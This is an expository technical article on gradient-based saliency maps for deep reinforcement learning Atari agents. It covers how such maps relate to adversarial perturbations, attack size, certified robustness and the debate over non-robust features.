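# Visualising non-robust features of deep reinforcement learning policies with gradient-based attribution maps

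## Atari agents, adversarial perturbations and non-robust features

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward. Over millions of these steps, training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy. When the observation is an image, the policy is a function of thousands of pixel values, and training does not require it to depend on the pixels a human player would watch.

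An attribution map, or saliency map, is an image that shows how much each input pixel affects a network's output. Some researchers use these maps to look for non-robust features, which are patterns in the input that help the network in normal use but that a small, deliberately computed change can make misleading. The term comes from work on image classifiers. Most of the work that applies it to maps of game-playing policies is by a single author, Ezgi Korkmaz, who uses the term more broadly, and this affects what a map can be evidence of.

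### What the network receives

Nearly all of these studies use Atari games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced a software interface to hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, to test whether one learning method can handle many different tasks. Four games recur in robustness studies. In Pong, the agent moves a paddle against a computer opponent, and scores run from −21 to +21. In Freeway, it guides a chicken across lanes of traffic. In BankHeist, it drives a getaway car through a maze while the fuel runs down, and in RoadRunner, it flees a coyote along a desert road. Scores from different papers are not always comparable because researchers evaluate agents quite differently, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) showed in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*.

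A raw Atari screen measures 210 by 160 pixels and has a palette of 128 colours. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), set the usual format, in which the screen is converted to greyscale, shrunk and cropped to 84 by 84 pixels around the playing area, and the last four pictures are stacked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the stack is needed because a single frame of Pong shows the ball's position but not its velocity. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes a version in which the agent chooses an action only on every fourth frame and the emulator repeats it in between. Each pixel in a stacked picture is the brighter of its values in two successive frames. The network receives 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers, so an attribution map has four values for each position on the screen,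 which the map's author must either combine or show separately.

### Q-values and the action gap

A DQN has one output for each available action. That output is a Q-value, $Q(s,a)$: an estimate of the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing as well as possible from then on. The agent takes the greedy action, $a^*(s)=\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$. The lead of the greedy action over the runner-up is the action gap:

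$$G(s)=Q(s,a^*(s))-\max_{a\neq a^*(s)}Q(s,a).$$

A change to the image alters the agent's choice only if it gives another action a higher Q-value than the originally greedy one. A pixel can therefore strongly affect every Q-value without changing the choice, if it raises or lowers them all by the same amount. Even a pixel with a weak effect can change the choice when the top two Q-values are nearly equal.

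Most of the agents in these studies refine DQN with double Q-learning, a duelling network, or both. Plain Q-learning uses the same noisy estimates to pick the best next action and to score it, which inflates the scores. Double Q-learning changes the training so that the current network picks the action and an older copy scores it. A duelling network has a different architecture, which computes a value $V(s)$ for the state and an advantage $A(s,a)$ for each action, and combines them as $Q(s,a)=V(s)+A(s,a)-\bar{A}(s)$, where $\bar{A}(s)$ is the average advantage. The state value is the same for all actions, so it drops out of the action gap. DDQN usually stands for double DQN, but papers use the abbreviation inconsistently. For example, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) cites the duelling paper for its DDQN agents.

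### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a network's input, computed to change the network's decision. It alters only the image the network receives and does not directly change the game's state. Its size is usually measured with a norm. A bound of $\epsilon$ on the $\ell_\infty$ norm means that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the common choice of $\epsilon = 1/255$ is one grey level in an 8-bit image. A bound on the $\ell_2$ norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. A bound on the $\ell_1$ norm limits the sum of the absolute changes, so an attacker can still change a few pixels drastically.

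The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the gradient of a loss $J$ with respect to every pixel and moves each pixel by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, which gives the perturbation $\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s J)$. For a policy, $J$ is the cross-entropy between the network's weighting of the actions and the action it currently prefers, so the step pushes the network away from that action. The same gradient, drawn as an image, is a gradient map. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that repeats the step several times while keeping the total change to each pixel within $\epsilon$.

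The Carlini–Wagner method works the other way round: it demands that the decision change and searches for the smallest perturbation that achieves this. For a Q-network Korkmaz writes the problem as

$$\min_{\hat{s}}\|\hat{s}-s\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_a Q(\hat{s},a)\neq\arg\max_a Q(s,a).$$

The length of the solution measures how close the state is to one where the policy would choose a different action, though a practical solver only approximates the minimum.

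Two groups working independently gave the first demonstrations on Atari policies in 2017. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied FGSM to agents trained with DQN and two other algorithms to play Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command. A DQN agent that plays greedily always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Most tiny changes to the input leave that action the same, so the gradient of the agent's loss is zero almost everywhere. They therefore computed the attack on a softmax of the Q-values, a smooth weighting that gives better actions more weight, but left the agent's play greedy.

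In many cases an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 0.001 cut the score by half or more, and the DQN agents were the most susceptible. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level, so saving the image in 8-bit form removes it, and no Atari screen could display it. The result therefore shows how close the decision boundaries lie in the network's continuous input space. For a given $\epsilon$, perturbations bounded in $\ell_1$ norm did the most damage. In one Pong state, the optimal $\ell_1$ perturbation added a fake ball below the real one. Perturbations computed on one agent also reduced the performance of other agents trained for the same game, though by less.

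Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, studied a single Pong agent with a smaller input of 42 by 42 pixels. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel barely affected the agent and noise of 0.05 hurt it badly, while FGSM succeeded at far lower levels. The comparison is not quite matched, because the noise could only brighten pixels and FGSM also darkens them, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Perturbing only every tenth frame did little, but reusing each of those perturbations on the frames in between worked as well as computing a new one for every frame, which suggests that neighbouring states share sensitive directions. When they attacked only at moments of high estimated value, about 120 perturbations per episode did much more harm than 125 spread evenly.

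Kos and Song also point out that Pong's six actions can only move the paddle up, move it down or do nothing. A perturbation can therefore change the greedy action without changing the play, so counting changed actions overstates the effect on play.

### SA-DDQN and what its certificate covers

Adversarial training exposes a network to perturbations while it learns, to try to keep its decisions the same under attack. Simply feeding attacked frames to an Atari agent mostly fails. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a Pong agent with half of its frames under attack, and a ten-step PGD attack still reduced its score to −21, the lowest possible. Their own method, SA-DQN (for "state-adversarial"), adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. Korkmaz calls it SA-DDQN because it is built on double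 DQN.

The penalty follows from a theorem. Let $B(s)$ be the set of observations that an attacker may show the agent in place of $s$. Zhang and colleagues prove that the reward lost to the worst attacker is at most a constant times the largest change that any observation in $B(s)$ can make to the policy's distribution over actions. For a greedy policy this change is either nothing or total, according to whether the greedy action stays the same. Hence the regulariser

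$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\neq a^*(s)}\big[Q_\theta(\hat{s},a)-Q_\theta(\hat{s},a^*(s))\big],\ -c\Big\},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $c$ is a small positive constant. The bracket is the lead of a rival action over the action that was greedy on the clean image. The two inner maxima pick the strongest rival and the observation that favours it most. Training pushes this worst-case lead down until the original action wins by at least $c$ everywhere in $B(s)$, at which point the penalty goes flat and stops influencing the weights. In effect the regulariser widens the action gap where it is narrowest. For the Atari agents, $B(s)$ is the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 1/255, and the input is a single frame without stacking.

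The inner maximum cannot be computed exactly for a network of this size. One variant of the method approximates it with PGD, which finds a bad observation that may not be the worst. The other uses a convex relaxation, a looser but tractable approximation of the network, to compute for every rival action $a$ an upper bound $u_a(s)$ on its lead anywhere in $B(s)$. If $u_a(s)\leq 0$ for every rival, this certifies that no perturbation within 1/255 can change the action in state $s$. Each certificate covers only one state and can be obtained only where the bound is tight enough.

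Over 50 episodes per game, the agents trained with the relaxation had certificates for all of their actions in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. The PGD-trained agents had none in any game, although the one for Pong lost no points under attack, so a missing certificate does not imply that a successful perturbation exists. Even a full set of certificates covers only the episodes played and the perturbations in $B(s)$. It does not cover rotating the screen by a degree or two or shifting it by a pixel, as Korkmaz (2023) did in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*.

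Korkmaz's 2021 paper describes SA-DDQN as certified at 1/255 without this qualification, and reports smaller Carlini–Wagner perturbations that changed the greedy action in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. The RoadRunner result does not conflict with the certification results, because more than half of the actions there were not certified. The Freeway discrepancy can be explained only by a difference in the agents or the visited states, or by an error in one of the computations.

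### Non-robust features and their looser use

The original definition comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider a classifier that assigns images $x$ a label $y$ of +1 or −1, and take a feature to be any function $f$ from images to real numbers, scaled to mean zero and unit variance. How furry an image looks could be one. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\geq\rho$ for some $\rho>0$. It is robustly useful if a correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation,

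$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\geq\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0,$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations allowed for $x$. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, with $\rho$ bounded away from zero, and fails the second for every $\gamma\geq 0$. The classification is always relative to a chosen $\Delta$.

An experiment supports this definition. Ilyas and colleagues slightly perturbed training images so that a standard classifier assigned each one to a new class, then relabelled the images with that class. The new labels look wrong to a person, but a new network trained on this set still classified unmodified test images well. The perturbations must therefore have carried information that generalises to real images.

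Not every adversarial perturbation carries such information. Ilyas and colleagues cite a construction of adversarial examples that exploit no non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of network weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are truly useful, arguing that a network should be able to learn good representations from truly useful features alone. For classifiers, the inference that a network uses a non-robust feature because a small change flips its output is therefore contested and needs separate evidence.

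The reinforcement learning papers mostly define non-robust features in a way that, in practice, includes any pixel or direction of high sensitivity. Korkmaz (2021) set single pixels to zero, recorded the effect on the Q-values or the action probabilities, and concluded that adversarial training removes sensitivity to some non-robust features and creates sensitivity to new ones. Her 2023 paper defines a high-sensitivity direction as a change, within a limit on perceptual difference, that pushes the expected reward below a set fraction of its normal level. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looks for the direction in which a step of fixed length makes a new action the best one, by the largest margin over the old one, and holds that moving along such directions "will uncover the non-robust features learnt by the reinforcement learning policy". None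 of these definitions requires the pattern to have helped the policy.

Without the requirement of usefulness, the definition covers many different things. A policy should be highly sensitive to the ball in Pong, since a competent player should act differently when it moves. A policy is also highly sensitive to an adversarial bug, which is not useful. Restoring the requirement would take a counterpart to the label $y$, perhaps the action that actually earns the most reward, and a distribution of states over which to measure the correlation. Choosing that distribution is awkward because the states an agent visits depend on its own policy.

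Shortcut features differ from non-robust features, although both terms describe a policy that relies on the wrong thing. A shortcut is a clearly visible cue that works in the game as trained but stops working when the game changes. Suppose a Pong policy placed its paddle by watching the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball. The opponent's paddle is many pixels large and bright against the background, so a perturbation of 1/255 could leave the cue intact, and it might well be robust by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. The policy would still fail if someone changed how the opponent moves. This failure comes from a change in the distribution of states, which the 2019 definition holds fixed, and a certificate at 1/255 does not protect against it. Finding a shortcut requires changing the game and checking whether the policy still plays well.

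## How a gradient becomes a map, and why an attack uses the same gradient

Sensitivity to small perturbations is easier to measure than reliance on a shortcut, because measuring it takes only the network's weights and a single image. The derivative of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, which computes derivatives for training, can also compute this derivative for every pixel in a single backward pass. Both the gradient map and the FGSM step use these derivatives.

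### The gradient map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the map its usual form, for image classifiers. They start from a linear model, which scores an image $I$ as $w^\top I+b$, so that the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear. Its first-order Taylor expansion around a particular image is, however, and the weights of that expansion are the derivatives at that image. For a policy with input $s$ and some chosen output $F$, the map gives input number $i$ the value

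$$M_i(s)=\left|\frac{\partial F(s)}{\partial s_i}\right|.$$

A bright spot therefore marks a pixel where a small change has a large effect on $F$. Simonyan and colleagues expect such pixels to lie on the object in the picture. This is an empirical claim about trained classifiers that the formula doesn't guarantee. Their results in a localisation contest gave it some support. They used the maps to draw boxes around objects and had an error rate of 46.4%, with a network trained only on image labels. The winning system, which was trained on object locations, had an error rate of 29.9%.

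For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest of the three channel values at each position. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, usually show only the last of an Atari agent's four stacked frames. Both conventions leave out part of what an attacker can use, because a perturbation can change all 28,224 of the agent's inputs.

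### Which output to differentiate

A Q-network has several outputs, and their maps of the same state can look quite different. The simplest option is to map the Q-value of the greedy action. This shows which pixels affect the estimate of future reward, much of which does not depend on the choice of action. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) report in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a double DQN agent playing Seaquest had an average state value of about 15 and an average action gap of about 0.04. A pixel that shifts every Q-value by 0.15, or 1% of that state value, has an effect almost four times the size of the gap but leaves the action unchanged. On a map of a single Q-value, such pixels can obscure the ones that determine the action.

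A duelling network estimates state value and action advantage in separate streams, so each can have its own map. Wang and colleagues draw one map from the value stream, $|\nabla_s V(s)|$, and another from the advantage stream at its preferred action, $|\nabla_s A(s,a^*(s))|$. The first shows what affects the network's estimate of how well the game is going. The second is closer to the decision, since the advantage stream alone determines which action is greedy. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018), a paper on agents that shoot monsters and collect medical kits, also draws separate maps for the value and the policy, using absolute derivatives for both.

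Because the network subtracts the average advantage, the raw outputs of the advantage stream can all rise or fall by the same amount without changing the Q-values. An advantage map computed from a raw output can therefore highlight pixels that cause only this common shift. Subtracting the average before differentiating removes these pixels from the map, which then shows how each pixel affects the greedy action's advantage relative to the average over all actions.

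The gradient of the action gap is $\nabla_s Q(s,a^*)-\nabla_s Q(s,a')$, where $a'$ is the action with the second-highest Q-value, so effects that change both Q-values equally cancel out. The gap is the most directly related to vulnerability of all these outputs, but it leaves out every action except these two.

Differentiating the log-probability of the greedy action compares it with every other action, each weighted by its own probability. This is the natural choice for policies that output probabilities. For classifiers, Simonyan and colleagues preferred raw scores when generating an image to represent a class, because the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. But explaining why an agent moved up rather than down requires comparing the actions. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) similarly notes that backpropagating from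 a softmax output gives a weighted contrast between classes, while backpropagating from a raw score does not.

### From the map to the smallest attack

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes counterfactual explanations, which identify the part of an input that would have to change for the output to change. The gradient of the action gap gives an approximate answer of this kind. Write $g_i=\partial G(s)/\partial s_i$ for the derivative of the gap and $\eta_i$ for the change to pixel $i$. To first order,

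$$G(s+\eta)\approx G(s)+\sum_i g_i\eta_i.$$

If no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, then no term in the sum can exceed $\epsilon|g_i|$ in size. The gap can therefore fall by at most $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. An attacker achieves this by lowering every pixel with a positive derivative and raising every pixel with a negative one, $\eta_i=-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, which is an FGSM step on the gap. The smallest $\epsilon$ that closes the gap is then

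$$\epsilon^*\approx\frac{G(s)}{\sum_i|g_i|}.$$

The terms in the denominator are the pixel values of the gap's gradient map before rescaling for display. Vulnerability therefore depends on the map's total brightness and on the size of the gap, which the map does not show.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) builds an attack on classifiers around this quotient. It computes the quotient for every rival class and takes the smallest, because the runner-up is not always the easiest class to reach. The same is true of actions. Suppose the runner-up trails by 0.3 and the absolute derivatives of that gap add up to 38, while a third action trails by 0.5 with a sum of 100. The third action needs a perturbation of 0.005, against 0.0079 for the runner-up. A map of the action gap would then show the wrong comparison.

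For other limits on the perturbation, the denominator changes. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state the general rule for a classifier's loss, which is that an attack bounded in one norm raises the loss by $\epsilon$ times the gradient's length in the dual norm. For an $\ell_2$ bound, that length is the Euclidean length of the gradient. For an $\ell_1$ bound, it is the largest derivative, so the best attack puts the whole perturbation on the brightest pixel of the map. In practice a pixel soon reaches black or white, and the attack of Huang and colleagues then moves on to the next brightest. The brightest pixels of a gradient map are therefore a guide to $\ell_1$ attacks, but the effect of the $\ell_\infty$ attacks used in most of the Atari work depends on the whole map.

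### A toy policy with four pixels

Take a policy with two actions and an input of four pixels, scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In the current state the pixels are $(0,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$, the action gap is 0.3 and the gradient of the gap is

$$g=(20,\ -15,\ 2,\ 1).$$

We assume for now that the gap is exactly linear in the pixels. The gradient map has values 20, 15, 2 and 1, so pixels 1 and 2 stand out and the other two are nearly dark. The absolute derivatives add up to 38, which gives a smallest attack of $0.3/38\approx0.0079$, or about 2/255.

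This attack is impossible. The derivative at pixel 1 is positive, so the attack would have to darken that pixel to lower the gap, but the pixel is already black. The attacker can still raise pixel 2 and lower pixels 3 and 4. The absolute derivatives at these three pixels add up to 18, so the corrected size is $0.3/18\approx0.0167$, a little over 4/255. On a screen with whole grey levels, each of the three pixels must change by five levels.

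The attacker therefore cannot use the brightest pixel on the map in this state. Taking the absolute value hides the derivative's sign, without which nobody can tell which pixels have room to move in the harmful direction. If the signs were random, about half the pixels of a black background would be unusable in the same way, which could matter a good deal in games with dark screens.

The example also shows why a bright map doesn't necessarily mean that a policy is vulnerable. A perturbation of 1/255, the radius used to train SA-DDQN agents, lowers the gap by at most $18/255\approx0.07$ and leaves it at 0.23. If the map scales its brightest pixel to white, dividing all four derivatives by 100 leaves the picture exactly the same, but the smallest attack, even without the correction, grows from 0.0079 to 0.79 of the full brightness range. Rosynski and colleagues compared scaling each frame separately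 with scaling over a whole video. Only scaling over the whole video keeps the frames comparable, and a reader still needs the scale and the gap to work out an attack size.

Many pairs of Q-values would produce the same gap. The greedy Q-value might have the gradient $(20,-15,2,41)$ and the other $(0,0,0,40)$. A map of the greedy Q-value would then be brightest at pixel 4, which hardly affects the choice.

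### The gradient of the softmax loss

Attacks on Q-networks mostly differentiate a cross-entropy loss instead of the gap. The loss needs probabilities, which come from a softmax with a temperature $T$:

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/T}}.$$

Let $a^*$ be the greedy action on the clean image, and keep it fixed while the image changes. The loss at a perturbed image $\hat{s}$ is

$$J(\hat{s})=-\log\pi(a^*|\hat{s})=\log\sum_a e^{Q(\hat{s},a)/T}-\frac{Q(\hat{s},a^*)}{T}.$$

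Differentiating the logarithm of the sum gives each action's gradient weighted by its probability. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the last term can go inside the sum, and at the clean image the result is

$$\nabla_s J=\frac{1}{T}\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,\big[\nabla_s Q(s,a)-\nabla_s Q(s,a^*)\big].$$

This is the gradient of the greedy action's log-probability with the sign reversed, so both gradients give the same map. It is a weighted average of comparisons between the greedy action and the other actions, divided by the temperature.

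With only two actions, the formula reduces to the gradient of the gap times a negative number:

$$\nabla_s J=-\frac{\nabla_s G(s)}{T\,(1+e^{G(s)/T})}.$$

For the toy policy, the factor that multiplies the gap gradient has a size of 0.43 at $T=1$, 0.47 at $T=0.1$ and about $10^{-11}$ at $T=0.01$. The gradient's direction stays the same, so in exact arithmetic neither an FGSM attack nor a map scaled to its brightest pixel would change with temperature. In 32-bit precision, a computer would return zero at $T=0.001$ because the probability of the second action is too small to store. The greedy policy is the limit as $T$ goes to zero, which is why Huang and colleagues needed a softmax for their attack. They set its temperature to 1.

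With more than two actions, the temperature also affects the gradient's direction. As $T$ shrinks, the probability of every other action falls exponentially, fastest for those with the lowest Q-values. The runner-up therefore dominates the gradient, which lines up with the gradient of the gap $G$ while its length shrinks roughly as $e^{-G/T}/T$. As $T$ grows, all actions approach equal weight and the gradient lines up with that of the average Q-value minus the greedy one. For a duelling network, this is the advantage map with the average subtracted.

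A temperature of 1 can be very high for an Atari agent. At the Seaquest gap of 0.04, the runner-up receives 96% as much weight as the greedy action, and any action within 0.1 of the best receives at least 90%. A cross-entropy map at $T=1$ would mix in many rival actions that may not interest an attacker.

Korkmaz uses this gradient in her 2024 paper as a direction of high sensitivity, and her algorithm applies the softmax without a temperature, which amounts to $T=1$. She justifies it with an approximation for small $T$,

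$$J(\hat{s})\approx\frac{Q(\hat{s},a^*(\hat{s}))-Q(\hat{s},a^*(s))}{T},$$

whose right-hand side is the lead of the new greedy action over the old one. For a step long enough to change the action, this is a good approximation. At the clean image, however, the two actions are the same, so the right-hand side is zero there and stays zero until the action changes. Its slope at $s$ is zero as well. The approximation therefore supports her definition, which concerns steps of a fixed length, but it does not show that the gradient at $s$ points in the direction of the best such step. That needs the network to be close to linear over the length of the step. The gradient's length also depends on the gap, which matters when someone pools gradients from many states.

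### Methods that produce a cleaner picture

Rosynski and colleagues trained agents on Breakout and Seaquest and judged plain gradient maps very poorly suited to debugging because they were so noisy. Researchers have developed several methods to reduce the noise, mostly for image classifiers. Each method changes the calculation, so the bound above, which holds only for the true derivative, no longer applies.

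Guided backpropagation changes how the backward pass treats rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the true gradient calculation, a signal passes back through a ReLU only if the unit was active. Guided backpropagation also sets negative signals to zero. Rosynski and colleagues found its maps the best and most stable of those they tried, where stable means that the highlights appear on most frames of a video. The maps helped them find two programming errors in the value stream of an agent that was already scoring over 3,000 points.

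Guided backpropagation loses the link between a pixel's value in the map and the output's sensitivity to that pixel. Suppose two hidden units both compute $\max(x,0)$ for a positive pixel $x$, and the output is the first minus the second. The pixel has no effect on the output, but guided backpropagation blocks the negative signal and gives the pixel a value of 1. An action gap is a difference of this kind, and the negative signals that guided backpropagation blocks run through the units that favour the runner-up, which an attacker wants to strengthen.

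Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer. Luo, Green and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*, applied it to a simulated drone that learns to fly into cubes. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ in a layer with $Z$ positions. The method averages the derivative of the action's probability over each channel and uses the averages as weights:

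$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial\pi(a|s)}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big).$$

Grad-CAM then enlarges the map $L$ to cover the screen. In the usual Atari network, the last convolutional layer has 7 by 7 positions, so each one covers a block of 12 by 12 pixels. Rosynski and colleagues got their best results from the first layer, which has 20 by 20 positions. Even with that layer, Grad-CAM did not show the oxygen bar in Seaquest, and its maps were often inverted. The map also does not reliably reflect the network's sensitivity, because the averaging lets positive and negative derivatives cancel, the maximum discards negative evidence, and a position where every channel is inactive gets zero however sensitive the network is there.

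Integrated gradients start from a baseline image $s'$, often a black screen, and add up the derivatives along the straight line to the actual image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(s)=(s_i-s'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(s'+t(s-s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\,dt.$$

The attributions for all pixels sum to $F(s)-F(s')$, so the map accounts for the whole difference in $F$ between the two images. That difference comes from a large change to the image, so the map gives little information about the effect of small changes around $s$. With a black baseline, the attributions for the toy policy are $(0,\ -7.5,\ 1,\ 0.5)$. Pixel 1 scores zero because it matches the baseline, although the gap is more sensitive to it than to any other pixel. A black patch of background where an attacker could draw a fake ball would also score zero.

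SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results. This average estimates the gradient of a smoothed network, whose output is the original network's output averaged over the noise. It therefore reflects the smoothed network's sensitivity rather than the original's, and the bound applies to the smoothed network. When the noise is about as large as the attack, the smoothed gradient may even predict the attack's effect better than the gradient at a single point. Variants that take absolute values or squares before averaging do not estimate this gradient, because derivatives of opposite sign add up instead of cancelling.

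Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output value and distributes it backwards through the network. In the basic rule, each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to each input's activation times its weight. For a ReLU network, this gives the derivative multiplied by the pixel value, so the toy policy again gets $(0,\ -7.5,\ 1,\ 0.5)$. Dividing by the pixel values recovers the derivatives wherever the pixel is not black. Popular refinements give positive contributions more weight than negative ones, which makes the map easier to read, but its values no longer equal the derivative times the pixel value.

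The plain gradient is therefore the best map for studying small perturbations, followed by SmoothGrad with signed averages. The speckle that makes a plain gradient map hard to read may be sensitivity that an attacker can exploit.

### Where the first-order argument fails

A ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay active, so the first-order formula is exact within each such region. Huang and colleagues attribute the success of FGSM to the surprisingly large size of these regions. If a perturbation leaves the region, the gradient changes, and $G(s)/\sum_i|g_i|$ can be too high or too low. The quotient at a single image is therefore only an estimate, and a guarantee would require a bound on the gradients across all allowed images, for every rival action. The estimate is easy to check by applying the predicted perturbation and seeing whether the action changes.

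DeepFool deals with curvature by taking a step, recomputing the gradients and repeating until the class changes. Its perturbations of image classifiers were about five times smaller than those of FGSM, and more than ten times smaller on the large ImageNet images. Part of this difference comes from the comparison method rather than curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured size by Euclidean length, which puts FGSM at a disadvantage because it changes every pixel equally, and they used a single $\epsilon$ for all images. Repeating the step also doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) discusses further.

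Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the first-order account on classifiers of small photographs. They trained networks with several defences at various strengths and attacked them with PGD, allowing changes of 0.5% of the pixel range, slightly more than one grey level. For every training method, the average length of the loss gradient predicted the share of successful attacks almost perfectly. This is good evidence that gradients explain most of the vulnerability at the scale of perturbation common in the Atari work. But the result concerns averages over many images, and the estimate for a single image can be well off even when the network fits the trend. The gradients were also much larger on test images than on training images. For an agent, the counterpart of test images would be states it seldom visited in training.

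Inactive units cause a more serious failure. An inactive ReLU contributes nothing to the gradient, even if a slightly brighter pixel would switch it on. For example, suppose the toy policy's gap has the extra term $-100\max(0,\,x_4-0.51)$, where $x_4$ is the value of pixel 4. At $x_4=0.5$ the term and its derivative are both zero, so the map does not change and pixel 4 is still the darkest. But raising pixel 4 alone by 3.4/255 now changes the action. This change is smaller than the 4.25/255 that the first-order estimate requires of three pixels together, and it is in the opposite direction from the one the gradient indicates for pixel 4. A softmax causes a similar problem when the greedy action has nearly all the probability, because the loss gradient almost vanishes however close the image is to the decision boundary.

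The last difficulty is that an $\ell_\infty$ attack adds up contributions from all pixels, including those too faint for people to see on a map. In an Atari input of 28,224 numbers, for example, 100 might have a derivative of 1 and the rest 0.01. On a map scaled to its brightest point, the faint ones look black, but they contribute 281 to the sum of absolute derivatives, while the bright ones contribute 100. An attacker who could not change the bright pixels would need an $\epsilon$ only 36% larger for the same first-order effect.

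With random noise, most of the contributions cancel because the signs of the noise do not match those of the gradient. If all derivatives had the same size, the worst perturbation of an Atari input would move the gap $\sqrt{28{,}224}=168$ times as far as typical noise that changes every pixel by the same amount with a random sign. Consistent with this, Kos and Song's Pong agent withstood random noise far stronger than the FGSM perturbations that defeated it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that in common networks with freshly initialised weights, first-order vulnerability increases with the square root of the number of inputs. They found the same growth after training when they enlarged photographs from 32 to 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, although sufficiently strong adversarial training removed it.

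## What maps of trained agents at play show

Most researchers who map Atari agents want to know what a policy relies on, not how to attack it, so they tend to choose methods that remove the faint speckle an attacker could exploit. In these observational studies, they train an agent, map selected frames and describe the regions that the maps highlight.

### Blurring a patch of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) set the pattern for later studies in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They used A3C, an actor-critic algorithm, to train agents to play Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. Each agent's network has an actor, which gives each action a probability, and a critic, which estimates the value of the state. The agent receives one 80-by-80-pixel greyscale frame at a time and carries information from earlier frames in a recurrent memory.

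They rejected plain gradients because the maps were hard to interpret. Their explanation is that moving an image along the gradient tends to produce a picture the game could never show. Their own map measures how much the output changes when a small patch of the screen is out of focus. For a frame $I$ and a location $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

$$\Phi(I,i,j)=I\odot(1-M)+A\odot M,$$

where $A$ is a blurred copy of the frame, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $M$ is a mask that peaks at $(i,j)$ and fades over a few pixels. The map's value at that location is

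$$S(i,j)=\tfrac12\,\big\|u(I)-u(\Phi(I,i,j))\big\|^2,$$

where $u$ stands for the actor's outputs before the softmax turns them into probabilities. A second map applies the same formula to the critic's value. Computing $S$ at every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 altered copies of each frame.

This map has a simple relation to the gradient. Write $d=\Phi(I,i,j)-I$ for the change that the blur makes. To first order,

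$$S(i,j)\approx\tfrac12\sum_a\Big(\sum_p\frac{\partial u_a}{\partial I_p}\,d_p\Big)^2,$$

so the derivatives count only in proportion to how much the blur alters each pixel. A white ball on black changes a lot. A plain stretch of background does not change at all and scores exactly zero, however sensitive the network is there, so the map cannot warn of an attacker who draws a fake ball in an empty area. The squares also count changes that all actions share. If a blur lowered all six of a Pong agent's outputs by 1, $S$ would be 3 although every probability stayed the same.

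The three agents played well above human level, and the maps changed what Greydanus and colleagues believed about them. The Pong agent won over 95% of its games, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching plain video, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But the maps highlighted almost nothing except the agent's own paddle while the ball approached, and highlighted the ball only after the winning shot. They concluded that the agent had memorised a sequence of moves that works against this one opponent.

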